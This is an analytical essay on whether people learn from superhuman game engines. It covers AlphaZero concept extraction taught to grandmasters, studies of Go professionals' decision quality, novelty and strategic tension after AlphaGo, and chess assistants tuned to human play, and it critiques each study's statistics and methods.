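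They started from AlphaZero's search, which picks one line of play over the others it considers. They assumed that the chosen line contains more of some concept than a rejected line does, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. If **z**⁺_t stands for a layer's activations after t moves of the chosen line, and **z**⁻_t for the same in a rejected line, the concept vector **v** is the solution to

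$$\min \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{+}_t \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{-}_t \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

For a concept that the chosen line avoids, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution. It needs an extra condition, such as a fixed margin between the two sides of each inequality, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy them all.

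In a layer with only two activations and a margin of 1, the chosen line's activations might exceed the rejected line's by (2, 0) after one move and by (2, −1) after two. The smallest vector that meets the margin in both cases is (0.5, 0), since 0.5 × 2 = 1 each time. It gives the second activation no weight, just as the sparsity penalty makes a probe give no weight to unnecessary activations.

Schut and colleagues also compared the chosen line with lines that branch off from it later, and ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally. Even so, one of the layers they searched has 16,384 activations, and a single position supplies far fewer inequalities than that. Some vector will therefore separate almost any two lines, so many of the candidate vectors describe nothing beyond the position they came from.

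### Filtering the candidates

Schut and colleagues searched for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late by using positions where two strong versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then looked for other positions in which the same vector separated the chosen line from a rejected one, and used these *prototypes* as teaching examples.

The researchers first taught the concepts to earlier versions of AlphaZero. For each concept, they chose the latest version whose top move matched the final network's in fewer than 20% of the prototype positions. They trained it to imitate the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For the concepts shown in the paper, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes taught the earlier version as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play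 would have.

As a control, other pupils studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved less on both the concept's prototypes and random positions. The prototypes were therefore good training material in general, and only part of the benefit was specific to a concept. The test also rewards imitation, so if AlphaZero misjudged every position of a certain type, a pupil could learn the misjudgement just as quickly and pass.

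Another filter measured novelty. Schut and colleagues fed positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then compared how accurately each set could reconstruct the concept vector:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}^{h}_i\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}^{a}_i\Big\rVert^2$$

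Here **u**^h are the directions from human games and **u**^a those from AlphaZero's. If the errors are 0.30 and 0.25, the score is 0.05. This second filter kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions k tested, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

In one late layer of AlphaZero's network, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857, so the human sample lacked at least 412 of AlphaZero's directions. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence of knowledge that people lack. It could also mean that AlphaZero's games contain unusual positions of no particular merit, though the raw positions were no more varied than the human ones. A high novelty score means that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games, but some grandmasters may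 already know the idea.

### Four grandmasters

All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the rounds before and after the training. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

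| Grandmaster | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this pattern of rises and falls have a standard error of at least 0.3. With the larger error, the gain would probably still be statistically significant, but much less clearly so. Results from the same player also aren't fully independent.

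The larger problem is that the study had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may only have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. If a player sees four plausible moves in each puzzle and is equally likely to pick any of them, learning that the most natural one is never the answer would raise the score from 25% to 33% without teaching any new idea about chess. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's continuations for unrelated positions, as some of the network pupils did.

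The method under test also supplied the puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move. The study therefore shows that grandmasters can learn to predict AlphaZero better in positions the method selected. It doesn't show that they win more games, and four players are too few to say how well other grandmasters would learn.

### A queen sacrifice that depends on one pawn

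In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. Each side spent one extra move, and the only difference from the grandmaster's position is that Black's pawn is on h6.

The difference matters a few moves later, when White's queen captures on d4. Black's knight moves to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight with a pawn. Black takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss worth three pawns on the traditional scale, and has no immediate checkmate. White would be lost without the earlier pawn move to h6. According to Schut and colleagues, that pawn leaves Black's king vulnerable, so White is better.

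Another puzzle for the same concept starts with a quiet queen move to d2. In one continuation, White later sacrifices a pawn by pushing it from in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and called the pawn push "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before training and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, often by placing one's own pieces better. They accept that this may not capture everything the examples have in common. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, so it is the combination that is new. The bishop move is convincing because one can see what changes when the pawn stays on its starting square. The general concept is harder to assess because nobody has stated it precisely enough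 to predict where it should fail.

### Seventy years of professional Go

In Go, players have been studying superhuman programs for years, and a far larger record is available. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game and scored each move with KataGo:

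$$\text{DQI} = 100 - [\,W(a_{\text{AI}}) - W(a_{\text{human}})\,]$$

If KataGo estimates a 52% chance of winning after its preferred move and 49% after the player's move, the *Decision Quality Index* (DQI) is 97, which is 100 minus the difference of three percentage points.

A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. A game that became new at move 10 scores 50. Scores tend to fall over time because more sequences have already been played.

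The quality of Go players' decisions changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of superhuman programs in 2017. Novelty jumped at about the same time. Ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points on average, while the first new move of each game improved by 1.11 points, which narrowed its gap below ordinary moves from 0.61 points to 0.09.

With a gain of 0.60 percentage points per move, a player gives away about 18 points less winning chance over the first 60 moves, 30 of which are theirs. But that is the winning chance if KataGo plays the rest of the game, and people are less reliable at converting an early lead.

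The figures give little support to the title's claim that novelty drove the improvement. Only one move in 60 is the first novel move, so its extra gain of 0.51 points adds less than 0.01 points to the average. Novel moves also remained slightly worse than other moves. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the better decisions.

### Memorised corners

Shin and colleagues found several signs that professionals did not improve only by memorising KataGo's moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and the quality of these moves rose too. Moves 21 to 50 improved, although 99% of games no longer matched any earlier recorded game by move 21. Players also made better replies after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred sequence.

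The competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale rejected this reasoning in a September 2025 post, *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* The player argued that these tests would make sense in chess, where players memorise whole positions, but that Go players memorise *joseki*, standard sequences for one corner, and combine them. In a practice game from the post, the whole-board position was new at move 7, but both players played only memorised corner moves up to move 36. Many early positions also offer more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and strong players know the replies to most of them. A move can therefore differ from KataGo's top-ranked move and still come from memory.

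Suppose players know 20 sequences for each corner. Ignoring symmetry and the order of play, the four corners can combine in 20⁴ = 160,000 ways. If everyone learns one more sequence from an engine, the number rises to 21⁴ = 194,481, so a single copied sequence adds 34,481 new combinations.

Shin and colleagues also added 600,000 moves from KataGo-style play to the database, treating them as if they predated AlphaGo, and the rise in novelty hardly changed. But 600,000 moves make only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, which could not cover even the new boards in this example. So novelty could have risen even if players were copying a great deal.

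The post's author also notes that an earlier paper by some of the same researchers found no improvement after move 60. A typical game lasts about 240 moves, and the author thinks the first 60 are rarely decisive and give each player only five to ten real decisions. On this reading, professionals have copied the engine's openings without understanding them well enough to play the rest of the game better.

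That conclusion goes further than the data allow, partly because of a flaw in the quality score that the author describes. Early in a game, a mistake worth one point on the board can lower a player's chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points. Once that chance is down to 10%, even a terrible move can't lower it by more than 10 percentage points. Late mistakes therefore often have little effect on the score, so players may have improved after move 60 without the score showing much of it.

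The objection gives good reason to doubt that professionals understand the moves they learn from the engine, but less reason to doubt the engine's valuations. A memorised corner sequence can be sound, and professionals who adopted the early 3-3 invasion have tested it against opponents with a strong incentive to refute it. If the invasion is sound, they have learned a correct valuation, though not necessarily the reasons for it.

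### When an engine grades the people who copy it

Both readings of the data depend on KataGo's scores. Suppose two moves are equally good, but KataGo rates one at 52% and the other at 48%. A player who switches from the second to the first gains four points in measured decision quality without playing any better. If players changed 15% of their moves this way, the average would rise by 0.6 points, about as much as Shin and colleagues found.

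Some of the improvement is probably still real. KataGo beats every professional in ordinary games, so when it rates one move much higher than another, it is right more often than not. But the scores are least informative where the engine has a systematic error. If professionals began leaving ring-shaped groups undefended because KataGo does, KataGo would still rate their play highly.

Better comparisons between players do not remove the problem. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) studied 750,990 moves from 25,033 professional games, about 30 per game, and also found that move quality rose after the first public release of a superhuman program. *Computers and chess masters* reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones. It also describes a natural experiment in which professionals serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly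 while their peers did.

The comparison with soldiers makes it likely that access to AI caused the change, although soldiers may also have had less time to practise. An engine measured the quality of the moves, so the experiment shows that access leads people to choose moves that engines rate highly. Results of games between the two groups would have been more informative. Overall results among professionals cannot show whether they play better, because the average player still wins half the time when everyone improves together.

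In *go lives*, Lantz discusses Shin Jin-seo's handicap victory over KataGo, a measure of Shin's strength that doesn't rely on an engine to grade his play. But no comparable match exists from before AlphaGo, so nobody can say how much of that strength came from studying AI. A series of handicap games between one fixed version of KataGo and players with different amounts of AI training would measure the effect of that training more directly.

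### More unresolved fights

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured a change in style rather than quality. They studied *strategic tension*, which is high when many parts of the board are unsettled and depend on one another.

For each position, KataGo predicts who will end up owning each point. Cerioli and colleagues use these predictions to identify contested areas. They then place an extra stone on a random empty point and record how the predictions shift. Two groups of stones, or a group and a contested area, receive a strong link if their predicted ownership shifts together and they are close to each other:

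$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\;\big|\overline{\Delta_i\Delta_j}\big|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_iE_j}}{19}$$

Here d is the distance between them, L₀ sets how quickly the link weakens with distance, and Δ is the shift in predicted ownership. The product is averaged over several extra stones. E reflects a group's liberties or the size of a contested area. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of all link strengths, which is higher when the links form one connected cluster. For example, three links of strength 1 give a tension of 2 if they join three groups in a triangle, but 1 if they join three separate pairs of groups.

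Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games from each four-year period. The total was fairly stable until 2007, then rose to a peak in 2016–2019 and stayed above its pre-2008 level afterward. Modern professionals came close to Leela Zero, whose tension was only slightly higher around the middle of the game.

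The rise therefore began about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues note that it coincided with early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to copy them. AI is a more plausible cause of the peak after 2016 than of the earlier rise, though whatever started the rise may also have contributed to the peak.

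General improvement seems an unlikely explanation, because tension falls as amateurs get stronger. Beginners create very high tension by fighting at close quarters all over the board. High tension alone is not a sign of good play, and random moves produced more of it than professionals' moves did.

It is also unclear how well professionals cope with the extra complexity. In close games since 2016, by KataGo's estimate, they almost never lost more than three points on a single move in the first 40. Such errors made up 5–10% of moves in the middle of the game and nearly 15% towards the end. Cerioli and colleagues give no matching figures for earlier professionals, so the data don't show whether players have become better at handling tense positions or just reach them more often.

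Because the tension measure relies on KataGo's ownership predictions, Cerioli and colleagues compared these with Leela Zero's in 50 positions from AlphaGo's games against professionals. The correlation was mostly between 0.70 and 0.98, and even where the predictions differed most, they broadly matched on which groups were alive. This makes it less likely that a quirk of KataGo produced the result. But the comparison covered only the predictions, not the historical trend. The two programs also learned by similar methods and share at least one serious blind spot.

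### Converging on the same moves

As professionals learn from the same few programs, their play has become more alike. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) describes an analysis of 300 years of Go games, in which human players' moves increasingly matched those chosen by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. The paper suggests that people copy the program's solutions and pass them on. Cerioli and colleagues cite research linking AI to better moves but less variety.

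According to Cerioli and colleagues, professional go openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised. They cite results from *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025), which covers 31,559 games between people from 2016 onwards.

Play could have become less varied even as novelty jumped. Suppose players once used ten corner sequences equally often, and 90% of them now use the same new one. Their games would differ more from earlier games but be much more alike, and the novelty score would measure only the difference from earlier games.

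We should expect some convergence if the engines are right, since players who find the best move will all find the same one. But convergence also makes later agreement weaker evidence, because once almost everyone has dropped a sequence, few games can show whether it works. A small error in the engine's valuation could then survive in human play, as it can in self-play.

### When the best move is poor advice

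Even a correct valuation may not help a player who cannot follow it up. This is the problem that Narayanan and colleagues examined in chess, with the network that predicts results when people of a given rating play on. If V^H and Q^H are the value and action value when that human plays on alone, the benefit of an assistant's move a is

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q^{H}(s,a) - V^{H}(s)$$

Suppose a player would score 50% from a position without help. Stockfish's choice wins by force but requires precise play, so the player would score only 45% after it. A simpler move would bring 62%. Suggesting the best move in theory would therefore lower the player's score by 5 percentage points, while suggesting the simpler one would raise it by 12. If the assistant can help only once in a game, it should wait for the position where its most helpful suggestion would raise the player's score the most.

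Stockfish's moves become more useful when the assistant helps more often, because it can also supply some of the difficult moves that follow. Narayanan and colleagues simulated 2,560 games for each setting. For players rated 800, moves chosen by human value did better than Stockfish's even when the assistant made up to half of the player's moves. For players rated 2400, this held only up to about 5%, and above that Stockfish's moves did better.

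The games with real players suggest that the network's predictions of human play also need correcting. It predicted that its moves would help players of every rating, but the strongest players did just as well with Stockfish's moves, so they evidently handled those positions better than predicted. A value function trained on human games can therefore be wrong about how people will play, much as one trained on self-play can be wrong about chess positions.

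Participants in that experiment took over after the assistant's move, so they could not reject it, and nobody tested whether they learned anything from it. Even so, the results suggest that grandmasters are better subjects than club players for testing a difficult idea, because they are more likely to find the moves that make it work.

The positions where help is most valuable also depend on the player. In a preliminary analysis, Narayanan and colleagues found that a weak enemy king was strongly associated with useful interventions for low-rated players but not for high-rated ones. They suggest that weaker players need help finishing an attack, while stronger players already know how. A coach could use this kind of analysis to choose which engine ideas to teach at each level.
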